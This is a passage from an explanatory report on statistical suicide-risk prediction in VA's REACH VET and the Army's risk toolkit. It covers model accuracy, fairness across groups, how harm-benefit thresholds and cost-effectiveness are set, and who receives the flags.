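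VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. The new version includes military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as predictors, and VA removed race and ethnicity. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the developers used records from 2016 to 2019, and some of the 650 predictors describe the area where a veteran lives instead of the veteran. The developers also used ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. An ensemble usually has no single list of weights, so a reporter would find it harder to spot a term such as "divorced and male".

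### Veterans involved with the criminal justice system

Veterans who have been arrested, jailed or released from prison also have a high suicide rate. Meerwijk and colleagues put the rate at about 150 per 100,000 a year for those in contact with VA's justice programs, compared with about 40 for other VA patients. The original REACH VET model had no variable for this history but still flagged many of these veterans. In 2018 data, they made up an estimated 0.8% of VA patients and 11.8% of the high-risk group. Past suicide attempts, diagnoses and heavy use of health services can raise a veteran's score even if the model has no data on arrests.

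Meerwijk and colleagues tested whether a model built for justice-involved veterans would do better for them than one built for all VA patients. They used five months of 2021 data, with an average of 42,464 justice-involved veterans each month, about 176 of whom attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days. They refitted REACH VET's model on all VA patients, using attempts and deaths together as the outcome, and flagged the top 0.1%. Then they fitted the same variables on justice-involved veterans alone and flagged as many of them as the first model had, about 672 a month.

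Among the justice-involved veterans flagged by the general model, 11.7% had the outcome, compared with 12.4% of those flagged by the specialized model. The share of cases missed fell from 55.1% with the general model to 52.7% with the specialized one. That amounts to four or five more people found each month, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers tested each model on the data they had used to fit it, so both would probably do worse on new patients.

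Adding variables did not improve the model. A simple marker for justice involvement made no difference. The researchers then added variables that clinicians had suggested: family discord, severe pain, a positive suicide screening and attempts that caused injury. The results were slightly worse, but the difference was again within the range of chance.

This weakens the assumption that a model must miss a group if it lacks a variable for that group's particular history. It doesn't settle the dispute over women, because justice-involved veterans had many other risk factors in their records, while a woman who has experienced sexual trauma may never have told VA about it or sought psychiatric care.

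### Removing race and measuring performance by group

The high share of justice-involved veterans among those flagged also shows why removing race from a model may not remove racial differences in its results. Diagnoses, prescriptions, use of care and place of residence can differ by race, so a model that uses them can reproduce much of the effect of race.

Removing race can also make some predictions less accurate. Suppose two groups have identical records but one has twice the suicide rate, for reasons the records don't capture. Without a group variable, the model gives everyone the same estimate, which is too low for the higher-risk group and too high for the other. Since the original model gave white veterans higher scores, removing race probably moved some flags to nonwhite veterans. Whether that helped depends on how well the race variable reflected real differences in risk.

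The old race variable grouped all nonwhite veterans together, including American Indian and Alaska Native veterans, whose communities have some of the country's highest suicide rates. Paulette Yazzie, an Air Force veteran from the Navajo Nation, told the Fuller Project that the model's priorities would lead to deaths. Under the 2017 weights, a white man's predicted odds of suicide would be about three times those of a Navajo woman with otherwise identical records.

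Oak Ridge's summary of the study behind version 2.0 reports "equitable performance across demographic groups" but gives no figures for women or for any racial group. A model can be equitable by one measure and not by another. Suppose 40 men and 20 women, in groups of equal size, will have the outcome, and a model flags 100 people from each group. If it finds four of those men and two of those women, its sensitivity is 10% for both groups, but its PPV is 4% for men and 2% for women. Flagging fewer women could raise their PPV to match the men's, but the model would probably then miss more of the women at risk.

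Results from health systems outside VA show that performance is hard to measure in small groups. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found differences by race, ethnicity and sex, but most of the margins of error overlapped and some were very wide. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, though one of the test sets contained only one such patient. Performance was also lower for Hispanic patients, especially in sensitivity.

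VA has far more patients, but suicide is rare enough that the same problem arises. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports 2,429 suicides among VA users in 2021. If the model flags about 2% of those who die, that is fewer than 50 people a year, perhaps five or fewer of them women. VA would have to pool several years of data to estimate the model's sensitivity for women with any confidence. Suicide attempts would provide more cases, but they would not show how well the model predicts women's deaths.

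### Risk and expected benefit

REACH VET estimates veterans' risk, not how much extra care would reduce it, although according to GAO, VA describes the veterans it flags as people who "may benefit from enhanced clinical care". VA did have some reason to expect that high-risk patients would benefit. When its staff reviewed the charts of patients in the top 0.1%, they found signs that some had received too little psychotherapy or had missed out on suitable medication.

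The people at highest risk may benefit less from a program than people at lower risk. Suppose one veteran has a 10% chance of a suicide attempt in the coming year, and a program of calls would lower it to 9.5%. Another has a 4% chance, which the same calls would lower to 2%. Calling 100 veterans like the first would prevent half an attempt on average, while calling 100 like the second would prevent two. A risk model would still rank the first veteran higher. The calls might help the first veteran less because that veteran already sees a therapist every week, or is in danger because of a problem that calls cannot solve.

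A risk model estimates P(Y = 1 | x), the probability of outcome Y for a person with records x. A model of treatment effect estimates the difference an intervention makes for that person:

P(Y = 1 | x, no intervention) − P(Y = 1 | x, intervention)

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without the intervention, so researchers try to assign it at random and compare similar people who did and did not receive it. In a simple version, they fit one model to the people who received the intervention and another to those who did not. They then run a new person's records through both models and subtract one prediction from the other to estimate the intervention's effect on that person.

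This requires a defined intervention. Under REACH VET, one clinician may arrange therapy while another reviews prescriptions, so the benefit of being flagged varies with the clinician's response. Nassif and colleagues suggest that this variation may be one reason evaluations have not found that REACH VET reduces suicide deaths. SAFEGUARD instead pairs each stage of a soldier's career with a particular program.

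Nassif and colleagues acknowledge that the soldiers their models select may not be the ones most likely to benefit, and that the chosen program may not be the best one for each soldier. They plan to measure how the program's effect varies. Soldiers complete a survey before the trial, and the researchers will use their answers and Army records to follow suicidal behavior for 12 months. The analysis combines a model of who drops out with a model of outcomes. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because the estimate can still be sound if one of the models is wrong.

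Even a well-run trial may show little about which soldiers benefit most. Once researchers divide the online program's planned 2,400 recruits into smaller groups, each group may have very few attempts. The recruits are all at high predicted risk, so the trial also can't show whether soldiers below the threshold would benefit more. SAFEGUARD's skills class doesn't select soldiers by risk, so its results could cover a wider range of risk levels. The team plans to use those results to adapt the class to different soldiers.

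Selecting people by expected benefit could also leave out those in the greatest danger if the available program does little for them. Nassif and colleagues propose identifying the high-risk soldiers whom a program does not help and testing other interventions with them.

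## False positives and where to set the threshold

Even if VA had a program that helped every veteran in danger, it would still have to decide how far down the risk ranking to go. Each additional veteran flagged could be someone who would otherwise die, but is much more likely to be a false positive. Where to stop depends on how often the model is right and how being flagged affects people who were flagged by mistake.

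### How accurate the original REACH VET model was

Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, tested the original model on VA records. For each of five months in 2018, they applied the 2017 weights to every patient alive at the start of the month, about 6.28 million people. They flagged the 0.1% with the highest scores, 6,276 patients on average, and checked who died by suicide or attempted it over the next 30 days.

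| Monthly average | Death by suicide | Suicide attempt or death |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among all patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| Cases among flagged patients | 3.4 | 324.8 |
| PPV | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases outside the flagged group | 98.1% | 85.5% |
| Rate compared with unflagged patients | 19 times | 170 times |

About one flagged veteran in 1,850 died by suicide within 30 days. With about 180 suicides and 6,300 flags a month, even a model that caught every death would have had a PPV of only 2.8% under the fixed quota. The real model caught only 1.9% of the deaths, so its PPV was about a fiftieth of that maximum. The quota doesn't explain why the model missed nearly all the deaths.

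REACH VET was already running in 2018, so if a clinician's call prevented a flagged veteran's suicide, that veteran counts as a false positive. Harris and colleagues think this made little difference, since an earlier evaluation had linked the program to only a 5% fall in documented suicide attempts and no fall in suicides. Even if the program had prevented half of the suicides among flagged veterans, the PPV without it would have been only about 0.11%.

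The estimate for deaths is also based on only about 17 deaths, an average of 3.4 a month over five months. Given the margin of error, the model's sensitivity is between 1.2% and 3.0%. That range includes the 2.2% its developers had found, so the new figure is not evidence that the model had deteriorated. VA had not kept its 2018 scores in a form the researchers could use, so they recomputed them with code that VA had checked. The results may differ slightly from what coordinators saw at the time.

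Harris and colleagues did not retrain the model to predict attempts, and a model built for that purpose might do better than 5.2%. They also tested the model's accuracy, not the value of the program, which could help flagged veterans in ways unrelated to suicide. Their figures describe a version of the model that VA has since replaced.

A single threshold can produce very different errors in different groups, as VA's results for veterans in contact with the justice system show. The model flagged 1.5% of those veterans and about 0.09% of the others. The PPV for attempts or deaths was fairly similar, at 6.8% for justice-involved veterans and about 5% for the rest, but the model missed 72% of cases in the first group and about 87% in the second. Veterans in the second group who went on to attempt suicide were therefore less likely to get a call.

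### The evidence from 53 studies

Low accuracy is common in suicide and self-harm prediction. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records and about 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In the cohort studies, which follow a group of people over time, the models flagged about 45% of the people who later died by suicide or were treated in hospital for self-harm. They correctly left between 93% and 95% of the other people unflagged, a measure called specificity.

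A specificity of 95% sounds high, but it means that the model flags one in 20 of the people who won't have the outcome, and there are vastly more of them. The effect is easiest to see with a likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by one minus specificity. It gives the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the outcome:

odds after a flag = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Spittal and colleagues found average likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. Suppose the ratio is 10, so that a flag multiplies the odds of suicide by 10. About 2% of people discharged from hospital after self-harm die by suicide within a year, which is odds of 1 to 49. A flag raises those odds to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%. In the general population, where the yearly rate is about 0.01%, the same flag raises the probability to only 0.1%.

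This also shows why PPVs from different studies are hard to compare. By Harris and colleagues' figures, a REACH VET flag multiplied a veteran's odds of suicide by about 19, roughly twice the average in the review. Yet its PPV was less than a hundredth of the 6% that Spittal and colleagues calculated for suicide. Spittal and colleagues assumed that 0.7% of people would die by suicide over a year, while Harris and colleagues counted suicides among all VA patients over 30 days, when fewer than three in 100,000 died that way.

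Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias. For self-harm, models caught 82% of cases in case-control studies, compared with 46% in cohort studies, so a hospital that relied on case-control studies would greatly overestimate how many cases its model would catch.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate to screen patients or to decide who gets treatment. They found that the models met one of 12 standard principles for screening and partly met another. The unmet principles included evidence that benefits outweigh harms and that patients find the screening acceptable. On treatment, they argue that an institution with an expensive service will set a high threshold, so most of the people who go on to self-harm or die will fall below it. Most of those above it will receive a service they may not need.

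One proposal is instead to assess the needs of every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm, treat the problems that can change and offer aftercare that trials have shown to work. Psychiatrists have made similar proposals for years. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) revisited a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were false positives. They recommended that mental health services settle on an adequate standard of care and try to give it to all their patients.

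That advice makes sense in an emergency department, where everyone in the group has recently self-harmed and someone will see them anyway. It is harder to apply to VA's 6 million patients. VA can't have a clinician call each of them every month, so it has to choose whom to call, and using a poor model may still be better than going by the date of a patient's next appointment. Spittal and colleagues show that the models miss most cases, but a missed case counts against a model only if some other use of the same staff would have reached that person.

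### Why a low PPV can be acceptable

Aida Seyedsalehi and Seena Fazel, psychiatrists at Oxford, think critics give positive predictive value (PPV) too much weight. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024), they argue that a low PPV may not be a problem if a flag does no harm and the help it brings has other benefits, such as preventing self-harm or accidental deaths.

In the REACH VET calculation for deaths, a veteran who attempted suicide and survived is a false positive. The flagged group included about 321 such veterans each month, nearly 100 for every one who died. Many others will have been ill, isolated or on the wrong medication without attempting suicide. VA chart reviews had found signs of inadequate treatment among high-scoring patients. All these people are false positives statistically, but a clinician who found them and arranged better treatment would not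 regard the call as wasted.

Doctors accept similar odds when they try to prevent strokes. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) notes that American guidelines recommend offering blood thinners to people with an irregular heartbeat once their yearly risk of stroke exceeds a threshold of between 0.6% and 2%. Nearly all of those patients would get through the year without a stroke even if they weren't treated, but they take the drug because a stroke is terrible and the drug helps prevent it.

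This comparison assumes that a safe and effective treatment is available. Cockburn and Large (2025) argue in *A clinician's guide to probabilistic suicide risk prediction tools* that suicide prevention has no equivalent of a statin, the cheap and well-tolerated pill that doctors can give to almost everyone at risk of heart disease. The available treatments have small effects. A nervous clinician who sees a high score may also feel obliged to take drastic action, such as admitting the patient against their will. Patients with high scores would suffer the consequences, even though most of them were never going to die by suicide.

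Cockburn and Large say that hospitalization does not prevent suicide and may increase the risk, though they acknowledge that it's unclear how much of the high suicide rate after discharge is due to hospitals admitting people already at high risk. Fazel, Runeson and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and benefits of probabilistic suicide risk tools*, reply that a hospital stay may prevent suicide in an acute crisis. They also want clinicians to be free to overrule a score, which would reduce the pressure to act on it.

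Part of this dispute comes from the choice of threshold. Both papers discuss OxSATS, an 11-item tool from Oxford that estimates the risk of suicide after self-harm. Cockburn and Large used a cut-off of 2% predicted risk and reported that the tool flagged 43% of the people who died. Fazel and colleagues, who all helped build OxSATS, replied that it flagged 82% at the main cut-off in their own validation study. Both numbers can be right because they come from different cut-offs, but neither shows which cut-off a hospital should choose.

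### Deriving a threshold from harms and benefits

A simple calculation clarifies the disagreement. Let p be the probability that a person will have the outcome if nobody intervenes. Let B be the expected benefit of the actual intervention to someone who would otherwise have the outcome. If a call prevents one in 20 of these deaths, B is a twentieth of the value of preventing a death, plus the value of anything else the call does for that person. Let H be the harm of being flagged.

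Suppose first that a flag harms only false positives. The person has a probability p of gaining B and a probability 1 − p of losing H, so the institution should act when

p·B > (1 − p)·H

Dividing both sides by p·H gives the ratio of benefit to harm that a flag requires:

B/H > (1 − p)/p

Other harms fall on everyone flagged, including the person whose life the intervention saves. A soldier who survives because of a flag may still lose a promotion over it. In that case the institution should act when

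p·B > H, or B/H > 1/p

For deaths, with p at 0.054%, B must be at least 1,851 times H under the first rule and 1,852 times H under the second. For attempts or deaths, with p at 5.2%, the figures are 18.2 and 19.2. The required ratios always differ by one, which is trivial when the outcome is rare. The difference would matter more for a model whose flags were right half the time, because the required ratio would double from one to two. At REACH VET's level of accuracy, the size of the harm matters much more than whether true positives share it.

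H is easier to picture when the unit is the harm of one unneeded phone call. The next table shows how large B has to be, in those units, when H is 1 and when H is 50.

| Harm to each person | Who suffers it | B required at 0.054% | B required at 5.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unneeded call | False positives | 1,851 | 18.2 |
| One unneeded call | Everyone flagged | 1,852 | 19.2 |
| 50 unneeded calls | False positives | 92,543 | 912 |
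| 50 unneeded calls | Everyone flagged | 92,593 | 962 |

Suppose an unneeded call takes half an hour of a veteran's time, and the care that follows a flag prevents one in 20 of the deaths that would otherwise occur. VA would then make about 37,000 calls for each death it prevented, taking about 18,500 hours of veterans' time. A veteran with 40 years left has about 350,000 hours ahead. Most people would probably think the calls worthwhile, even if each one also caused some worry.

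If each flag did 50 times as much harm, the equivalent of 25 lost hours, the total would be about 926,000 hours, or more than a century, for each death prevented. Hours are a crude measure, since lost time and death are not really on the same scale, but losing a promotion would harm most soldiers much more than losing 25 hours. A model and threshold that could be well worth using to decide who gets a friendly phone call could be indefensible if commanders used them to choose whom to promote.

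Some of the 5.2% column's large apparent advantage is illusory, because only about 1% of the events it counts among flagged veterans are deaths, so B is smaller as well. Someone who cared only about deaths would get nearly the same answer from both columns. Counting attempts strengthens the case for flagging to the extent that the intervention prevents attempts and that preventing a nonfatal attempt is valuable in itself, which it surely is.

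Seyedsalehi and Fazel's argument fits into the calculation with one more term. Let b be the benefit of the intervention to someone who would not have had the outcome, such as relief from an untreated depression. The first rule becomes

p·B > (1 − p)·(H − b)

If b is larger than H, the right-hand side is negative and the institution should act however low p is. This is the strongest reply to complaints about false positives, because it makes PPV irrelevant to whether a flag does more good than harm. But it weakens the case for using the model. If a call helps people whether or not they are suicidal, many patients below the threshold would benefit too. The institution needs to rank people only because it lacks the staff to call everyone, and suicide risk may not be the best way to rank them.

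At the other extreme, if the intervention prevents nothing and has no other benefit, B and b are both zero, so a flag isn't justified even if the model is very accurate.

Spittal and colleagues describe two situations in which they think a model's PPV would be high enough for clinical use, and both imply a PPV of nearly 80%. Under the first rule, an institution would need that much certainty only if a mistaken flag did three or four times as much harm as a correct one did good. That might be true of a long involuntary hospital stay with little therapeutic value, but not of a phone call. They don't derive their standard from harms and benefits in this way, and their worry that services will neglect everyone else doesn't depend on it.

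The calculation applies to each person's own risk, but PPV is an average over everyone flagged. The last veteran to make the list has a lower risk than the first, so a list can be worthwhile overall and still be too long. Applying the calculation to each person requires well-calibrated probabilities, which a ranking alone does not provide.

It also assumes that people below the threshold get the same care as before. Cockburn and Large fear that they won't, because an overstretched service may treat a low score as a reason to turn someone away. That person may have serious problems that have little to do with their risk of suicide this year. When a flag shifts care from one person to another, H should also include the harm to the person who loses care.

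### Net benefit and who sets the weight

Statisticians use the same reasoning to compare whole models. Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, after weighting the false positives by how bad a false alarm is. They usually divide by the number of people scored:

net benefit = true positives/N − w × false positives/N

N is the number of people the model scores. The weight w is H/B, the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct one. It also equals the odds at the threshold, so someone who would act at a probability of t has a weight of t/(1 − t). Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

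*When impact trials are not feasible* gives an example from kidney medicine. Patients need minor surgery before they can start dialysis, and a doctor might prefer to operate on five patients too early rather than on one too late. The weight is then one-fifth, and the doctor should operate once the probability that a patient will need dialysis reaches one in six, or 16.7%. The weight reflects the preference of a patient or clinician, so analysts use a decision curve, which plots net benefit over a range of weights.

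REACH VET's results show that the same flags can produce a net benefit or a net loss, depending on the weight given to false alarms. In an average month of 2018, it flagged 325 veterans who attempted suicide or died by it and 5,951 who did neither. If 100 false alarms are as bad as one correct flag is good, the false alarms offset the benefit of about 60 correct flags, leaving a net benefit equal to 265 correct flags with no false alarms. If 10 false alarms are that bad, they offset the benefit of about 595 correct flags, and the result is a net loss of 270.

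Flagging 0.1% of VA patients is better than flagging nobody or contacting everyone if finding one more case is worth between about 18 and 3,300 false alarms. Below that range, it is better to flag nobody, and above it, to skip the model and contact every patient. Within the range, a different cut-off, such as 0.5% or 1%, might do better than 0.1%, but the published figures do not show results for other cut-offs.

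*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* reports a similar pattern among people receiving medication for opioid dependence. Its model of self-harm and suicide over 30 days had no advantage over screening everybody at risk thresholds up to 0.06%. A decision-maker who sets the threshold at 0.06% is willing to accept about 1,700 false alarms per case, so a model that leaves anyone out misses cases they would want to find. At a threshold of 0.15%, the model still identified 69% of the people who harmed themselves or died by suicide.

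Data alone cannot determine w. Researchers can measure how often people lose sleep, friends or jobs after a flag, but someone still has to decide how many such losses one prevented suicide attempt is worth. The kidney patient can discuss their own tradeoff with a doctor and choose an earlier or later operation. A risk-flagging model scores everyone before any such conversation, so the institution deploying it normally makes the judgment for all of them.

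An institution may also judge false alarms differently from the people it flags. An agency that is blamed for deaths but seldom hears about stalled careers will be inclined to set w too low. A hospital worried about the cost of follow-up could set it too high. Seyedsalehi and Fazel want models to accommodate the different attitudes of clinicians and patients. They suggest, for example, that a patient with good support at home might be referred or admitted to hospital only at a higher predicted risk. That works when a clinician and patient look at a probability together, but not when the patient doesn't know there is a threshold.

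An institution could ask people like those it plans to score how they would weigh false positives against missed cases, then publish the weighting it chose. Veterans would probably disagree, and soldiers might answer differently depending on whether a flag led to a chaplain's visit or an entry in a commander's file. The institution would still have to settle on a number, but people outside it could see that number and challenge it.

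### Thresholds set by capacity

Harris and colleagues trace REACH VET's 0.1% cut-off to the early finding that the suicide rate among patients above it was 30 times the average. VA did not choose it by weighing harms against benefits. A high concentration of risk is a good reason to look at a group first, but it doesn't show where to stop, since the next 0.1% may also be at high risk. Flagging a fixed share of patients still limits the demand on staff time, with an average of 42 names a month at each of about 150 VA facilities.

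Other health systems have chosen very different thresholds. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* describes a pilot at Kaiser Permanente in Washington State in which the model identified the 5% of patients at highest risk, and staff saw a flag on the records of those with appointments at one mental health clinic. A 5% threshold is workable at a clinic where the patients are coming in anyway, but across VA it would flag about 314,000 people a month, or 2,100 per facility.

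The share of suicides that occur among flagged patients depends heavily on the cut-off. For veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals, *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* estimates that the 20% at highest risk include 55% to 66% of those who later die by suicide, and the top 60% include at least 90%. The researchers wanted to target only some patients because intensive case management takes so much labor that they did not expect it to be cost-effective for everyone.

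There are good reasons to limit the number of names to what the staff can handle. If coordinators receive more than that, the calls get shorter and some veterans never get one. B then falls for everybody on the list, including those in the most danger. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention alarm fatigue, in which clinicians see so many false alerts that they stop paying attention. A steady number of names also lets a hospital plan.

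But a capacity threshold gives false alarms a weight, even if nobody chose it, because the risk of the last person on the list implies a value of w. REACH VET applies its quota hospital by hospital, so one hospital might stop at patients whose risk is twice as high as at another. It would be hard to justify this difference by saying that an unwanted call is twice as harmful at the first hospital as at the second.

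A capacity threshold also flags too many people when staff have time to spare. A hospital shouldn't flag someone whose risk is too low to justify the harm of a flag, even if a coordinator has time to follow up. And when the recipient is a commander reading a dashboard, staff time may not limit the number of flags at all, because showing one more soldier's record takes almost no effort.

An institution could calculate both limits and apply the stricter one, working down the ranking until the expected harm of a flag exceeded its expected benefit or the staff ran out of time. If time ran out first, the people remaining above the harm-benefit limit would be those the institution had reason to help but could not. Their number would be useful in a budget request, but a fixed 0.1% cutoff doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

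The institution can also set a different threshold for each response. A caring letter does little harm and could go to many people at modest risk. A clinician's call takes more time and may alarm some people, so it needs a higher threshold, and anything coercive needs a much higher one. Improving the response can also lower H without changing the model. For example, the SAFEGUARD team adapted a suicide prevention course for veterans into a group program for soldiers built around mental toughness, and Nassif and colleagues expect the new presentation to carry less stigma. A soldier who was a false positive will have spent five sessions learning skills that may be useful anyway.

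### How accurate a model must be to justify its cost

Ross, Kessler and colleagues calculated how accurate a suicide risk model would need to be to justify its cost in American primary care. They simulated patients divided into 1,000 levels of risk and gave those above a threshold a $76 evaluation, followed by one of two interventions. Follow-up calls cost $96 and had reduced suicide attempts by 17% in earlier trials, while cognitive behavioral therapy cost $1,088 and reduced attempts by 53%.

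They called a program cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 for each additional year of life in good health. These are the PPVs it would need, using each person's risk over one year:

| Intervention | PPV for suicide attempts | PPV for suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and follow-up calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Evaluation and cognitive behavioral therapy | 1.7% | 0.15% |

The required PPVs are so low because calls are cheap and suicide destroys so many years of life. At a PPV of 0.8%, about eight of every 1,000 people a clinic flags would attempt suicide within the year. For those 1,000 people, the program costs about $172,000 and prevents one or two attempts. Doubling or halving the suicide rate in the simulated population hardly changed the required PPV, but it greatly changed the sensitivity a model needed to reach it.

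REACH VET's 0.054% for deaths is just below the 0.07% needed to justify calls, but it covers only 30 days. If the flagged veterans' risk dropped to the VA average right after that month, their risk for the full year would still be about 0.085%, which is above the threshold for calls. To justify therapy, their risk would have to stay at about three times the average for the rest of the year. The 5.2% for attempts or deaths exceeds the thresholds for both calls and therapy within the first month. On these figures, the original model was accurate enough to justify inexpensive calls if they work about as well for flagged veterans as they did in the trials.

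Ross and colleagues based their estimates of the calls' effect mostly on people who had sought help in an emergency department, often after a suicide attempt. A veteran who gets an unexpected call may respond less. Halving the estimated effect doubled the required PPV, to 1.6% for suicide attempts. The researchers therefore supported pilot projects but considered it too early to introduce any particular model on a large scale.

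Spittal and colleagues object that a model can pass this test and still miss most of the people who need help. When the intervention was a call, the simulated model had to catch only 17% of suicide attempts, at a specificity of 95%, to pass. Many of the people such a model would miss might have benefited from a call. This is a reason to look for a better program, but it doesn't show that the simulated one wastes money.

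The results of economic models can also depend heavily on assumptions about what would happen without the tool. Botchway, Tsiachristas and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effectiveness of implementing a suicide prediction tool (OxMIS) in severe mental illness*, modelled the tool's use in England. They assumed that clinicians working alone would select half their patients for intensive management, that the tool would select a quarter, and that this management would reduce the risk of suicide by 10%. In the model, the tool saved money and slightly improved health. Some of the saving presumably came from giving intensive management to fewer people, so a service that already reserved it for a small minority might save nothing.

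Ross and colleagues left out harms such as stigma because nobody had measured them in primary care. In their model, a dollar's worth of harm to each flagged person would raise the required PPV as much as a dollar of program spending per person. If being flagged did $172 worth of harm, the cost per person would double, and so would the required PPV, to about 1.6% for attempts. If being flagged cost each soldier an average of $10,000 in lost pay and prospects, calls would be worthwhile only if about 47% of those flagged would otherwise attempt suicide within a year. The average PPV for self-harm in Spittal and colleagues' cohort studies was 17%.

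## Who receives the flag

A flag can cost a soldier $10,000 in pay and prospects only if it influences someone with power over the soldier's career. The commanders who use the Army's toolkit have that power, but the clinicians who receive REACH VET's flags do not.

### From dashboard to phone call in REACH VET

Once the monthly list appears on a hospital's dashboard, the REACH VET coordinator has a week to assign each new name to a clinician, notify that clinician and record that this was done. According to GAO, the clinician is the veteran's mental health provider if there is one, and otherwise a member of the primary care or mental health staff. The clinician has another week to check the veteran's health record for gaps in care, such as missed appointments, and then contact the veteran.

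If a veteran appears on the list again, the clinician decides whether another call would help. Most names are repeats. Between February 2017 and June 2021, the model produced 351,234 flags for 98,814 veterans, and it flagged more than 1,400 of them over 20 times. On average, each of VA's 140 medical facilities had only about 13 new veterans a month to call.

VA also uses the dashboard to check whether staff complete each step. Clinicians tried to contact 86% of flagged veterans in December 2018 and 99% as of June 2022. These figures count attempts, so they don't measure how many veterans answered or how carefully clinicians reviewed the records.

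Officials at all seven facilities in GAO's review said they already knew most of the flagged veterans, who were in care. This limits both what the program can add and how much it intrudes, because the flag often goes to someone who was already treating the veteran. One official thought REACH VET helped most with patients who are often in the hospital but have no contact with its mental health staff, such as people newly diagnosed with cancer.

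### How the Army came to show risk records to commanders

The Army's toolkit grew out of its 2010 report on suicide prevention, known as the Red Book. According to *Can Access to Data Prevent Army Suicides?* (Ramchand and Kelly, 2016), the report said existing systems failed to "adequately inform leaders of high risk behavior". It proposed dashboards as a stopgap until the Army could connect its databases.

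Lieutenant General Susan Lawrence, then the Army's chief information officer, explained the reasoning in 2013. When the Army reviewed suicides, it kept finding that several people had each known something about the soldier but "no one person knew it all". Contractors had offered to build a dashboard in five years for $70 million or in two years for $40 million, but the Army's vice chief of staff gave her two months, according to Federal News Network's *Army uses dashboard technology to combat suicides*. The interim version drew on 14 data sources.

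According to Ferrell's *R2/ASAP Risk Reduction/Commanders Risk Reduction Toolkit (CRRT) Overview and Demonstration* (2022), the Army gave a pilot version of the toolkit to commanders in one battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division in January 2014. It published the public notice of the new record system, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2014), on May 1, more than three months later. The pilot included information such as drug tests, criminal records, domestic abuse and mental health conditions that limited a soldier's duties. The Army planned to add financial problems, eviction notices and changes in marital status. In June 2015 an Army official told Ramchand and Kelly that the developers had not yet produced guidance on how leaders should use the system.

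The current toolkit replaced the dashboard in 2020 and runs on Army Vantage, the Army's main data platform. It had reached the National Guard and Army Reserve by April 2021 (Christ, 2021, *Army Vantage’s CRRT Completes Rollout to All Army Components*). Army Directive 2021-10 set the rules for the toolkit that month.

Ferrell, who managed suicide prevention programs at the command that runs Army bases, listed 19 kinds of risk event in a 2022 briefing. They include traffic violations, failed substance abuse treatment, suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. A leader can see up to ten years of a soldier's history on a timeline, along with reports of domestic violence or child abuse. The data also include how many appointments the soldier had in the past 45 days and has in the next seven. Army Times reported that the toolkit shows when a soldier last filled a duty-limiting prescription but does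 not name the drug.

Ferrell's briefing gives different access to different people:

| Who | A soldier's risk events | A soldier's personnel data | Unit totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and battalion commanders and their senior sergeants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their staff | No | Some, if the commander approves | No |
| Commanders and senior sergeants at brigade level and above | No | Yes | Yes |
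| Their staff | No | Some, if the commander approves | Yes |
| Risk reduction coordinators, who approve accounts | No | No | Yes |

Unit totals can still identify individuals. A brigade commander sees monthly counts for units up to three levels down, as well as each soldier's personnel data. If a company of 120 soldiers shows one suicide attempt in a month, the commander may be able to work out who it was. The briefing does not mention a minimum count below which the toolkit hides totals.

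Before using the toolkit, leaders must complete training that covers at least the Privacy Act and information security. Such courses teach leaders to protect records, but not how to judge a soldier's risk today from a suicide attempt eight years ago. The U.S. Army's directive also sets no deadlines like VA's. A leader might never open a soldier's profile, or might act on it without talking to the soldier or a clinician. Randy Lane, the Army's director of analytical assessments, said in 2020 that leaders who noticed a possible problem would contact the appropriate experts, but the directive does not require them to.

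The directive gave the Army two years to move these rules into its health promotion regulation. *Health Promotion and Suicide Prevention* (U.S. Army, 2023), a memo from Fort Cavazos in Texas, still cited the regulation's 2015 edition in August 2023, four months after that deadline. The toolkit has meanwhile grown to include up to 50 risk factors, according to a later Army article republished by MilitarySpot.

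Vantage, the platform beneath it, is also expanding. In a September memo, the U.S. Army (2025) ordered its headquarters and major commands to move to the platform by March 31, 2026. It is less clear how many commanders use the toolkit. According to *Soldiers across the Army compete in 'Vantage Edge'*, the U.S. Army's account of a February 2026 competition, many soldiers and leaders don't know about the platform's dashboards.

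### What RAND's experts advised

In August 2014, during the pilot, the research organization RAND brought together 11 experts in behavioral health and military leadership for half a day. They considered a hypothetical company leader who learns from the data that a newly arrived soldier once attempted suicide.

They agreed that the leader should first consult a behavioral health provider, who can better interpret the information. They wanted the leader to approach the provider, not the other way around, so that the soldier could go on trusting the provider. They also agreed that the leader should treat the soldier like any other new arrival. If new soldiers normally get a "buddy", the leader might choose an especially mature one, but should not assign a buddy to this soldier alone. The leader also should not bring up the past attempt unless the soldier does.

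The experts disagreed about whom else to tell. Nine of the 11 favored informing the leader's superiors, on the view that senior leaders should know whatever a company leader knows about a soldier. Only five favored telling people lower down, such as a sergeant or chaplain. The main worry was that someone would let the information slip, and junior leaders may have more chances to do so because they may deal with the soldier more often. But a senior officer who is more discreet than a sergeant could still harm the soldier, because the officer may have more influence over the soldier's next assignment. The toolkit is stricter than most of the panel wanted, since it does not show an individual soldier's risk events to anyone above battalion level.

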